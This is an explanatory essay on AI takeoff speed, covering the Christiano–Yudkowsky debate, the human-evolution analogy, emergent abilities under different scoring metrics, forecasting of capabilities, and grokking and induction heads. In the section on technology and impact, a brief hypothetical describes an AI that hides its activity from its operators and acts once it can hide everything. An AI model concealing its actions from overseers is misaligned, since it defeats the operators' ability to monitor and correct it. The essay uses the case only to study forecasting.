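Christiano made the disagreement measurable by predicting that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He calls this a slow takeoff, though doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, compared with about 3% today. He reasons that an AI slightly worse than a superintelligence would still be enormously valuable, so its effects on the economy should appear before a superintelligence does.

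The test does not quite measure whether AI improves smoothly. A commenter discussing *a slow takeoff might still look fast* simply adds AI output to human output and supposes that AI output triples every year. The table also includes faster AI growth and assumes that human output rises by 3% a year.

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output, relative to human output, when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of total output in the four years before |
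|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 97% | 119% |
| 5 times | 32% | 49% |
| 10 times | 12% | 26% |

Only the first row passes, because total output must at least double in the four years before. AI output grows at a steady rate in all three rows, so a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition could happen without any jump in AI.

Yudkowsky expected the prediction to fail for a different reason. He thinks rules and bureaucracy keep most inventions from affecting output. He argues that designing a vaccine can take a day but getting permission to sell it takes years, and that a driverless car that copes with 99% of situations is worth almost nothing. World output could then stay on trend until an AI was powerful enough to bypass the obstacles. Christiano answered that factories, computer chips, robots and solar panels leave plenty of room for growth, and that at least one country would probably be willing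 to build. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* also argues that forecasters rely too much on world output.

Output may have failed the test at least once before. AI Impacts, a research group that studies technological progress, looked for periods when output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It lists the millennia between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC as a likely case, though estimates of output that far back are very rough.

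The two men did agree on one sign to look for. Yudkowsky said that if AI became so widespread that it clearly caused world output to grow 10% in a year, he would take it as the beginning of what Christiano predicted. Christiano thought such growth very likely. He repeatedly asked for a comparable sign that would favour Yudkowsky's view, but got little that would appear well before the end.

### From a nearly complete technology to its impact

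Yudkowsky mainly objects to Christiano's assumption that a precursor with 95% of the technology will have at least 10% of the impact. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work, but they have not travelled a tenth of the way to the moon. He also knows of no currency that appeared a year before Bitcoin, used 95% of its ideas and had a tenth of its transactions.

An AI's effect on the world can jump even if its ability improves steadily. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators might do nothing suspicious, because it could still be caught, while one that could hide everything might act immediately. Alexander gives a simpler example, in which an AI's effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a report in a minor journal of progress on some test, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes the whole of society.

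This is a good argument against inferring smooth effects from smooth progress, but a weaker one for expecting AI ability itself to jump. Christiano answered that inventions usually start out poor and take a lot of work to become important. The Wright brothers' aeroplane, for example, had to become much better before it mattered. He expected large jumps mainly in areas where few people are working, and regarded nuclear weapons as about the most abrupt case that seemed plausible.

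Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, stated the difference most clearly in a conversation with Christiano and Yudkowsky a week later. She considered how long an AI working alone would take to improve itself to a vastly superhuman level. A weak system would never get there. Cotra suggested that, as AI improves, Yudkowsky expects the time to drop from infinity to something quite short, whereas Christiano expects it to drop to something very long and then keep falling. Christiano agreed that this was probably the main disagreement.

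Christiano guessed that this time might halve every year. Two years is 8,760 times as long as two hours, or about 13 halvings. An AI that needed two years would therefore appear about 13 years before one that needed two hours, and would finish long before the faster one could exist. Yudkowsky accepts that the slower system would come first, but not that it would come years earlier. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

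### How far back the threshold lies

In the same conversation, Christiano said he thinks the difference between chimpanzee and human brains is mostly size, plus more of the kinds of change already under way in primates. Brains had been growing at an accelerating rate in both primates and birds long before humans appeared, and chimpanzees were already exceptionally clever animals. If there was a threshold, he thinks it came well before the two lineages split and was followed by a long, fairly gradual climb.

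Yudkowsky objected that if brain size were enough, larger animals should have reached human-level intelligence first, since a big brain would take a smaller share of a dinosaur's or an elephant's resources than of an ape's. Because neither did, he thinks our ancestors must have had better algorithms, or ways of processing information, which made additional neurons more useful. The elephant is a poor example, because its cortex has far fewer neurons than a person's. Yudkowsky answered a similar point about connections between neurons by saying that an elephant could have added the missing ones with few extra resources.

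Cotra pointed out that this argument shows improvement between dinosaurs and humans but does not place any major improvement between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his view did not require one there, though he expected that many smaller changes had occurred. This concession matters because, if the common ancestor already had nearly all of the design, the human case looks more like enlarging a working design, as AI companies have done for years, than discovering a missing ingredient. Enlarging a system could still carry it over a threshold, but developers would at least see it growing.

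Christiano also made a rough estimate by extending the relationship between brain size and intelligence among people down to a brain the size of a chimpanzee's. The result was about four standard deviations below the human average, or an IQ of 40, which seemed to him roughly right for a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky replied that most people with an IQ of 40 have brain damage and are not scaled-down versions of other people. The estimate also extends a loose relationship far beyond the range in which anyone has measured it, so it is weak evidence.

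Yudkowsky did offer one observable sign. If systems like GPT-3 stopped improving with size and needed a new architecture, or basic network layout, that would suggest that humans also differ from other apes in design. Christiano asked what would count as new, since developers change the design slightly with every model. He estimated that even the transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3, was only about a factor of three ahead of an older one that had been refined to a similar degree. The sign is hard to use because Yudkowsky preferred not to say which innovations would qualify, as he did not want to help anyone find them.

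### Whether developers also overlook simple changes

Christiano's reply assumes that developers will not leave a simple, powerful improvement unused for long. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined this assumption in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He gave a 50% probability that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% probability that people will continually pursue all simple yet powerful changes to their AIs.

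If Christiano needs both answers to be yes, and they are independent, he has only a 15% chance of being right. Ngo does not draw this conclusion. He calls the argument plausible but far from fully convincing, and says that writing about it moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because many other considerations matter. The 15% figure may also be too low, because even clumsy developers who keep choosing the more useful system are selecting for usefulness, which evolution was not doing.

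Ngo considers three possible reasons why other animals lack advanced culture. Culture may be of little use to a species whose other skills are not close to human level (40%), useful but hard for evolution to select for (45%), or too complex for such a species to acquire (15%). Only the second explanation fits Christiano's account well. The other two suggest that culture becomes useful or attainable only once other abilities reach a certain level, and the same could be true of AI.

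To show how the value of culture might rise sharply, Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland on the accuracy of copying. If each generation copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill lasts for an average of 1/(1 − p) generations, counting the one that invented it.

| Chance of copying a skill correctly | Average number of generations it lasts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |
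| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |

Going from 90% to 95% adds ten generations, one more than going from 0% to 90%. Huberman and Hogg used the same calculation for chains of computation, and it makes a threshold effect in human culture plausible. But skills differ in difficulty, so a species that copies a little better might start to preserve fishing methods, then huts, then boats, and its total stock of skills would rise more evenly than any single skill.

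On the second question, Ngo points out that AI researchers have overlooked important ideas before. Many of them dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of early networks. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees.

The effect of a late discovery depends on how ideas interact with computing power. If cheap computing can substitute for good ideas, steady growth in computing power will keep progress smooth even when ideas arrive irregularly. If a good idea is a way of using computing power, the longer it goes undiscovered, the larger the jump when someone finds it. Ngo suspects that AI has moved from the first case towards the second, though he is very unsure.

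He also questions whether developers really optimise for usefulness. Training optimises whatever is easy to measure. GPT-3 learned to predict text, and its makers hoped that broader skills would follow, as they had from selection for survival. Christiano had already agreed that unselected abilities can leap during the training of one system, but he saw no sign of such leaps in the field as a whole, where developers compare many systems and keep the useful ones. People can also make up for what an AI lacks, so an AI that does half of a job well can already earn money, whereas an animal has to manage its whole life unaided. This supports Christiano's view of the economy more than his view of ability.

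Christiano expects that by the time AI becomes dangerous, companies will be spending so much on every promising approach that nobody can get far ahead. Yudkowsky thinks important inventions often come from slightly outside the main area of investment, and worries that someone might spend a billion dollars on the decisive approach before anyone else has spent a hundred million.

### Culture as a one-time gain

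Other objections start from the role of culture. Quintin Pope, who also works on AI, argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that the human leap came from removing a bottleneck that AI does not have. Nearly everything an animal learns in its life is lost when it dies. Its genes carry information forward, but they change very slowly. Culture let humans keep some of what each generation had learned.

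Pope estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. The estimate assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. It also assumes that just one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the lasting culture. These inputs are guesses, and an update to one brain is not obviously comparable to a change in a species' genes. But even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, culture would still advance about a hundred times as fast as evolution.

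AI developers put most of their computing power into a single large training run, rather than repeatedly running billions of steps of learning, throwing the result away and making one small change to the design. They discard earlier models, but training each new one takes far more computing power than training the last. If each took ten times as much, all the earlier models together would have taken only about 11% as much as the newest. Even perfect reuse of that work would bring a modest gain, far smaller than the one culture brought to humans.

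The cultural intelligence hypothesis, which Herrmann and her colleagues tested on toddlers and apes, supports a related objection. Our ancestors lacked both the skills to learn from a culture and a rich culture to learn from, and each lack prolonged the other. Once both began to grow, they reinforced each other. But language models have had humanity's accumulated writing to learn from since the beginning, and have been under constant pressure to use it. The stock of knowledge available to them will not suddenly expand until AI systems add a great deal to it.

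If culture is the main explanation for the human advantage, that undermines the claim that a small change to an individual mind produced all of it. A jump in AI would still be possible, because a model's ability to use its training text could improve suddenly. Culture also does not fully explain why only humans began to accumulate so much of it. Something about human brains made that possible, and young children learn much faster than apes, which suggests that teaching does not account for the whole difference.

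Pope accepts that a fast takeoff could happen in other ways. AI systems might take over much of AI research, or might gather new training data for themselves much faster than people can. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human transition, and argues that forecasts should rest on evidence about those mechanisms, not on human evolution.

### What remains of the inference

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers arguments from the human leap and from brain size for a jump in AI around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. It finds neither convincing. Against the argument from the human leap, it follows Christiano in arguing that if evolution had been selecting for human kinds of success all along, there would probably have been creatures with chimpanzee-sized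 brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable.

Another problem with the argument from brain size is that if more hardware brings outsized gains, developers have every reason to buy it, and should already be using enormous amounts by the time AI approaches human ability. The gains would come suddenly only if something else, such as a new algorithm, suddenly made the extra hardware worth having. This is similar to Yudkowsky's picture of our ancestors, in whom better algorithms made bigger brains more useful. But a jump in AI would then depend on whether such an algorithm remains to be found, which we can't learn from the human example.

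AI Impacts says it could change its mind if individual humans were radically superior to apes on particular measures, and if this superiority explained human success better than shared knowledge does. The experiments with apes partly meet the first condition, since people learn sequences and odd-one-out tasks many times faster. The second remains open, because everyone tested had grown up in a human culture.

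By 2025 Yudkowsky was making part of the cultural point himself. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, he and Soares write that language and science may have been thresholds for our ancestors but not for AI, since AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start. They still think AI will "probably" cross critical thresholds, but their argument no longer depends on the human threshold recurring. They argue that AI progress might be uneven for other reasons, such as poor long-term memory, an inability to keep learning, or the feedback that begins when AIs build better AIs.

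The inability to keep learning is the most interesting of these, because it resembles the bottleneck that Pope describes. If a system works something out during a task and then loses it, a way to keep and share such lessons could release a gain that had been building up unused. That gain may be much smaller than the one from culture, since most of human knowledge is already in the training data. The analogy with apes can suggest this possibility but cannot establish it, though the possibility is specific enough to check.

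The human case is thus fairly weak evidence that AI ability will jump. It shows that small changes can produce large gains, which hardly anyone disputes, but the conditions that made the human leap so abrupt are mostly absent from AI development. Ngo adds that even Christiano's gradual scenario is much faster than any mainstream forecast, so Christiano being entirely right would be little comfort to anyone expecting decades to prepare. None of these replies limits how large the gap could eventually become, since a large gap could also open gradually.

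## Sudden gains on test tasks as language models grew

Human evolution happened only once, but AI developers can train the same kind of model at many sizes and give each one the same test. Between 2020 and 2022, such tests produced the best-known evidence that abilities can appear suddenly. The results also started a dispute about whether the jumps came from the models or from how researchers scored the tests.

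### Arithmetic, BIG-bench and other tests

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested each size on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 random problems of each kind. The researchers put some solved examples before each question, a method called few-shot prompting, and gave no credit for partly correct answers. They also asked the models to restore words in which a random symbol separated the letters.

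| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Restoring a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.6% | 4% |
| 2.7 billion | 9% | 0.8% | 7% |
| 6.7 billion | 12% | 0.9% | 11% |
| 13 billion | 56% | 8% | 27% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80% | 67% |

Three-digit addition appears to improve suddenly in the largest model, which is 13 times the size of the next largest. OpenAI trained no models between those sizes, so the results cannot show how steep the rise was.

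The largest model had probably not memorised the answers. The researchers searched its training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test and found only 17, and the model's mistakes included failing to carry a one. It was far from superhuman, getting a fifth of three-digit sums and about three quarters of four-digit sums wrong.

In 2022 a large group of contributors released BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Two of the authors of the paper by Wei and colleagues sorted 210 of the tasks by hand, according to how scores changed as models grew:

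| Pattern | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Scores rose smoothly | 58 |
| Near chance until the larger GPT-3 or LaMDA models | 25 |
| Near chance until PaLM | 42 |
| No model did better than chance | 45 |
| None of these | 40 |

Google's LaMDA and PaLM models had up to 137 billion and 540 billion parameters, respectively. By this count, 67 tasks, or about a third, showed an emergent ability, including spotting irony, unscrambling words and finding logical fallacies. Wei and colleagues thought the best candidates for future emergence were the tasks that every model failed, such as sudoku, writing programs and finding a checkmate in one move. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent, but were surprised that a relatively low share of arithmetic and mathematics tasks were.

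They also collected results from other tests, and recorded the smallest model that had clearly succeeded:

| Ability | Model | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Solving word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU test) | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
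| Avoiding common falsehoods (the TruthfulQA test) | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

On the last of these tasks, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its basic design was unsuited to the task. PaLM later succeeded without the design changes they had proposed, using about eight times as much compute. Flat performance across many model sizes is therefore poor evidence that a method has reached its limit.

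The size at which an ability appears can vary between models. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, even though they were trained with more compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and changes to the design may explain this. At first, training models to follow instructions seemed to help only those with at least 68 billion parameters, but another team soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion.

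### How scoring can turn smooth progress into a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that most of these jumps come from the scoring. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose that a model's average loss per token falls smoothly as its number of parameters, N, grows:

loss = (N/c)^α

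Here c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. Because loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, the chance that the model gets a token right is

p = e^(−loss)

This also rises smoothly. But if an answer has n tokens and all of them must be right, the chance of a correct answer is pⁿ, assuming that errors are independent. The average number of wrong tokens is n(1 − p), which changes in direct proportion to p. For an answer of ten tokens, the two measures give very different impressions of the same progress:

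| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% | 0.1 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two errors per answer but adds only three percentage points to the score. Going from 0.7 to 0.9 also removes two errors but adds 32 points. Someone who saw only the scores would think the model had learned almost nothing in the first step and a great deal in the second.

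Small tests make this worse. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, so it will usually seem to have no ability.

The same reasoning applies roughly to GPT-3's three-digit sums. If every answer had three digits and errors were independent, scores of 0.9%, 8% and 80% would mean that the models got about 21%, 44% and 93% of individual digits right. The first increase, of 23 points, took one doubling in model size, and the second, of 49 points, took nearly four. Accuracy per digit therefore rose more slowly per doubling during the second increase, while the score for whole answers rose faster. The calculation is crude, because many of the answers have four digits and a mistake in carrying can spoil more than one digit. Schaeffer and colleagues also accept that errors are not independent, and assume independence only because it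 reproduces the shape of the published curves.

Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, since the answer can be a single letter. The usual score gives a point only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. If a model gives the correct option out of four a probability of 24% and divides the rest equally, each wrong option has slightly more than 25%, so the model gets no point. If the correct option rises to 26%, the model gets the point. When many questions cross this threshold at about the same model size, the total score jumps.

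### Tests of the scoring explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first checked their account on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Scoring whole answers produced the familiar jump, but improvement was smooth when they scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens to add, remove or replace to correct an answer. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) calls the first metric "hard" and the second "soft". With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on whole answers. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula pⁿ predicts.

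The researchers had to rely mostly on published results for other companies' models. BIG-bench has 39 preferred ways of scoring, and the emergent abilities identified by hand appeared under only four of them. Two of those four, the multiple-choice score and exact match with the correct answer, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. If the jumps came from the models, they should have appeared under most reasonable measures.

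They then used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under the multiple-choice score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and the correct answer, so it reflects small changes in confidence.

Finally, they deliberately created jumps in vision models, where researchers had not reported any. They trained small networks called autoencoders to compress photographs and reconstruct them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the images whose error was below a chosen limit, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with networks that recognised handwritten characters by giving credit only if a network classified every character in a set correctly.

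This experiment proves that the choice of metric alone can produce a jump, but it cannot prove that every jump in a language model has that cause. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that language models might still have emergent abilities, and that their doubts concerned the ones reported so far. Stanford HAI's announcement, *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), was less careful and said that large language models "are not greater than the sum of their parts".

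They also warned that, with so many combinations of task, metric and model family to search, a few would probably look like emergence by chance. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics for each and results for about ten model families, or some 88,000 combinations.

### When the whole answer is what matters

One reply is that all-or-nothing scoring often measures what people care about. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one faulty line may not run. If a model's accuracy per token rises smoothly from 0.7 to 0.99, the model still crosses a threshold from useless to useful on ten-token answers, because every token must be right. For the same reason, long tasks with many steps are much harder for AI agents than short ones.

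The reply is correct, so anyone worried about what AI can do in the world should still expect some abilities to appear suddenly. But the jump would not show that the model had found a new way of thinking, and someone tracking the right measure could have anticipated it.

### Jumps that remain under smoother measures

Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation in 2022 and found it incomplete. They rescored three BIG-bench tasks in which models write out an answer, this time giving partial credit for overlapping words or similar meaning, and all three still showed a jump. They also pointed out that a lack of partial credit cannot explain jumps on tasks where the model chooses between options.

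Wei and colleagues next examined the loss on six emergent tasks. On every task it fell steadily with model size, even among small models that scored near chance, so these models were improving in a way the scores didn't measure. This supports Schaeffer and colleagues. But on the three multiple-choice tasks, the models' average log-probabilities for the right and wrong answers moved together until the models reached a certain size. The two then separated, and the scores rose at the same point. Wei and colleagues attribute the earlier fall in loss to larger models giving fewer extreme probabilities. A model that becomes less overconfident will have a lower loss, even if it still can't tell which answer is right.

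Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that the Brier score, where lower is better, has the same weakness. On a test with four options per question, a model that gives a random option a probability of 100% scores 0 when it is right, which happens a quarter of the time, and 2 when it is wrong, for an average of 1.5. If it instead gives each option 25%, it always scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, half its earlier average, without having learned anything about the subject.

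A smooth fall in the Brier score is therefore evidence of growing ability only once the score is better than that of an even guess. Du and colleagues checked this on their own models, not on LaMDA, so they did not directly refute the earlier result. But they showed that replacing a jumpy measure with a smooth one can hide a real change as well as remove a false one.

### Abilities that appear at a particular loss

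Du and colleagues proposed comparing models by loss rather than size. A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a larger one trained on less, and they suspected that the two would have the same abilities. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them on 12 tasks at regular points during training. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on different amounts of text.

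On each task, models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. Scores on eight of the tasks, such as answering trivia questions and understanding a passage, improved from the beginning. On the other four, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved steadily. Two of these tasks consisted of exam questions, one in English and one in Chinese, and the other two consisted of mathematical word problems. None of the 28 smaller models rose much above chance on any of the four.

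To check whether the scoring was responsible, Du and colleagues measured the probability that the models gave to the correct option on the two sets of exam questions. This continuous measure also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. They therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss.

The new definition also explains why abilities seem to appear at a particular size. For a fixed amount of training text, they use a scaling law of the form

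L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^a

where L∞ is the loss that no model can go below and N₀ and a are positive constants. If an ability appears when the loss falls below η, a model needs at least this many parameters:

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/a)

If a is 0.3, for example, halving an ability's threshold distance above L∞ requires a model ten times as large. A small error in estimating the threshold can therefore cause a large error in predicting which model will cross it.

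This is the best evidence that some abilities have a real threshold, although scores rose gradually after the loss fell below 2.2. Du and colleagues call it surprising that four different tasks share a threshold. It is less surprising given that the Chinese word problems are translations of the English ones, and both sets of exam questions test similar knowledge. The figure of 2.2 also depends on the training text and on how a model divides it into tokens, so it cannot be applied to other models. No one predicted the threshold. Du and colleagues found it by looking at the results, and they do not guarantee that there are further thresholds at lower losses.

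*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern in much simpler models, which learned to recall and continue a sequence that appeared earlier in their input. Larger networks learned this after fewer training examples, but in one experiment networks of every size learned one part of the skill at a loss of about 0.065 and another at slightly over 0.1. In a second experiment, the smallest network did not fit this pattern. Du and colleagues compare their own result to grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has learned its training examples.

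### What "emergence" should mean

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, covers about 100 papers. Krakauer and colleagues note that most of these papers equate emergence with a sudden gain. Under the stricter definition that Krakauer and colleagues use, researchers would have to look inside the network for a new and simpler organisation.

Krakauer and colleagues give the example of OthelloGPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. Its training data included no boards, but researchers found a representation of one inside it. That could be emergence, even though nobody had enlarged the network and no score had jumped. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious, because another team concluded that the supposed board was a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and the evidence that the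 network used it to choose moves was weak.

They also describe a jump that would be real but not emergent. A computer program may do nothing useful until its last part is in place and then work perfectly. If training gradually builds something similar inside a network, the network's performance could rise abruptly when the last part is complete. They would call this engineering, since training built each part. Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion about combined abilities works in the same way.

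Their definition helps decide whether a network has changed how it solves a problem, but it doesn't settle the argument about takeoff, because a jump of this kind would surprise people just as much whatever they called it. Krakauer and colleagues also point out a weakness in the comparison with phase transitions. These usually have a single control variable, whereas "scale" in a language model refers to billions of parameters, a vast body of text, or both. The fact that water changes abruptly with temperature is therefore no reason to assume that abilities must change abruptly with scale.

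### Predicting scores before training

A jump in scores can look smooth in hindsight and still come as a surprise. Schaeffer and colleagues drew their smooth curves after OpenAI had trained its largest model, but a forecaster has to predict that model's scores without seeing them. Wei and colleagues saw that loss was falling on all six of their tasks, but they could not use this to predict the model size at which scores would rise.

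One common approach uses compute to predict loss, then loss to predict the score. Errors in the first stage can grow in the second. Suppose a forecaster expects a future model to get 90% of tokens right, and it gets 93%. On ten-token answers where every token must be right, the forecast score would be 35% and the actual score 48%. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes predictions of task scores as much noisier and less reliable than predictions of loss. One reason is that developers continue to train a model after its main training run, for example to follow instructions, which can change its scores a great deal without changing the compute used for that run.

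Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, tested how often the second stage works by reanalysing existing data on loss and task scores. Once the scores had been suitably transformed, a straight line fit closely in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could also change the trend completely. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that a trend in small models will continue. The other 61% of cases were not necessarily sudden jumps, though, because a curve can depart from a straight line in many ways.

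In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues found that finetuning, which is additional training on examples of a particular task, makes an ability appear in weaker models than ordinary prompting does. They also found that the amount of finetuning data determines how far the point of emergence moves. Researchers can therefore finetune today's models with different amounts of data, see how the point moves, and extend the pattern to estimate when a future model will manage the task with only a few examples in its prompt.

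The method provides information that ordinary scores don't, since a model that scores at chance may still improve with finetuning. But forecasters have to know which ability they are looking for and have examples of it, so the method would help less with an ability nobody had thought to test.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (November 2026) describes a method that makes the test easier instead of training the model further. The model receives part of a correct solution, or a stronger model influences its choice of tokens. Researchers can vary the amount of help, and with no help the test is the same as the original. The multi-token calculation shows why this could work. A model that gets 70% of tokens right will complete only 3% of ten-token answers, but 17% if it receives the first five tokens. Differences between small models then become large enough to measure, and researchers can use the results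 to build a scaling law for larger ones.

The method's developers report that hints help predict accuracy at larger scales and from fewer samples. They expect the method to extend to emergent abilities on long tasks for AI agents. Those tasks would be a harder test because an agent can often reach the same goal in many ways, so there may be no single correct solution to reveal in part.

Other researchers have the more modest aim of using small models to choose between sets of training data before paying for a large run. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews several such methods. This choice only requires predicting which of two options will turn out better. To warn about a dangerous ability, forecasters would have to estimate roughly when it will appear, and even a method that ranks models perfectly is not enough for that.

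## Abrupt learning inside neural networks

A test score can jump because of how researchers count right answers, so a jump doesn't prove that the network itself changed suddenly. To check, researchers save copies of a network at many points during training, or examine its parameters to work out how it reaches its answers. Most of this work uses networks much smaller than commercial language models, because small networks are easier to understand and cheap enough to train hundreds of times.

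### Grokking

In modular arithmetic, numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed limit, so on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of such operations. Their most striking example was division modulo 97, which has 97 × 96 = 9,312 possible problems, since division by zero has no answer. The network trained on half of them. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that the symbols stood for numbers.

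The network got nearly all of its training problems right within 1,000 steps, each of which adjusts the parameters once. On the other half of the table, it did little better than chance (about 1%) for 100,000 steps. Its accuracy then climbed to nearly perfect by about a million steps. Power and colleagues called this delayed success grokking. Until then, the network seemed to have only memorised its examples, and its loss on the unseen problems rose for most of the first 100,000 steps.

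The delay is long only when examples are scarce. On a related task, with 25% to 30% of the table used for training, removing another 1% of the data increased the typical time to success by 40% to 50%. At 45% per cut, five cuts would make it about 6.4 times as long. With larger training sets, accuracy on unseen problems lagged less behind accuracy on seen ones. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the networks never learned the rule, even with 95% of the table.

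In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark induced grokking on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on tasks like modular arithmetic. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023), Miller, O'Neill and Bui found it in linear regression, a basic statistical method that involves no neural network. Grokking is therefore not a sign that a system has become especially intelligent.

### A mechanism that forms before accuracy rises

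Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network had learned when it grokked. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these, and it began to succeed on the rest after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. The finished network added two numbers, a and b, in three steps:

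1. It converted each number to an angle, so that a became 2πka/113 for some whole number k, called a frequency.
2. It combined the two angles into the angle for a + b. Numbers wrap round automatically, because a full turn of the circle returns to the start.
3. It scored every possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 for the right answer and less than 1 for any other.

One frequency alone barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is too large by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113. The network therefore used five frequencies and added the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the wrong one scores 1.4.

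Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network perform much worse. Removing everything except the five reduced its loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had been hurting its performance.

They could then go back through training and measure how well the network would have done with only these frequencies and how well without them.

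| Epochs | Inside the network | Loss on unseen problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training examples | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The method based on angles gradually forms | Still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade | Drops suddenly |

The new method was in place well before the network's performance improved. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a training technique that constantly pulls parameters towards zero. The method based on angles uses smaller parameters than memorising does, so weight decay favours it. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or something similar. But the division network that took a million steps had no weight decay, so another feature of training may sometimes have the same effect.

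Here a smooth internal change produced the jump. Windows on Theory compares such cases to an athlete whose jumps get steadily higher but who suddenly starts to clear a one-metre hurdle. But the smooth progress was visible only in hindsight, because Nanda and colleagues had to decode the finished network before they knew what to measure. They could not predict when the jump would come, and their measures apply only to this task. Doing the same for a commercial model would be far harder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internal workings, says that methods for explaining these workings have lagged behind the growth in capabilities.

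### Induction heads

Language models provide a clearer case of sudden internal change. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which control how information passes from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If a text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B.

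Their example was the opening of the first Harry Potter book, in which the name "Dursleys" consists of three tokens: "D", "urs" and "leys". When the name first appears, a head in an earlier layer adds to each token some information about the token before it, so "leys" is marked as having followed "urs". When the model next reaches "urs", the induction head, in a later layer, finds the token that followed "urs" last time and raises the probability of "leys". The same rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones. It can also make predictions worse. After two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", the model predicted another at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", and its loss on "Potter" rose when the induction heads formed.

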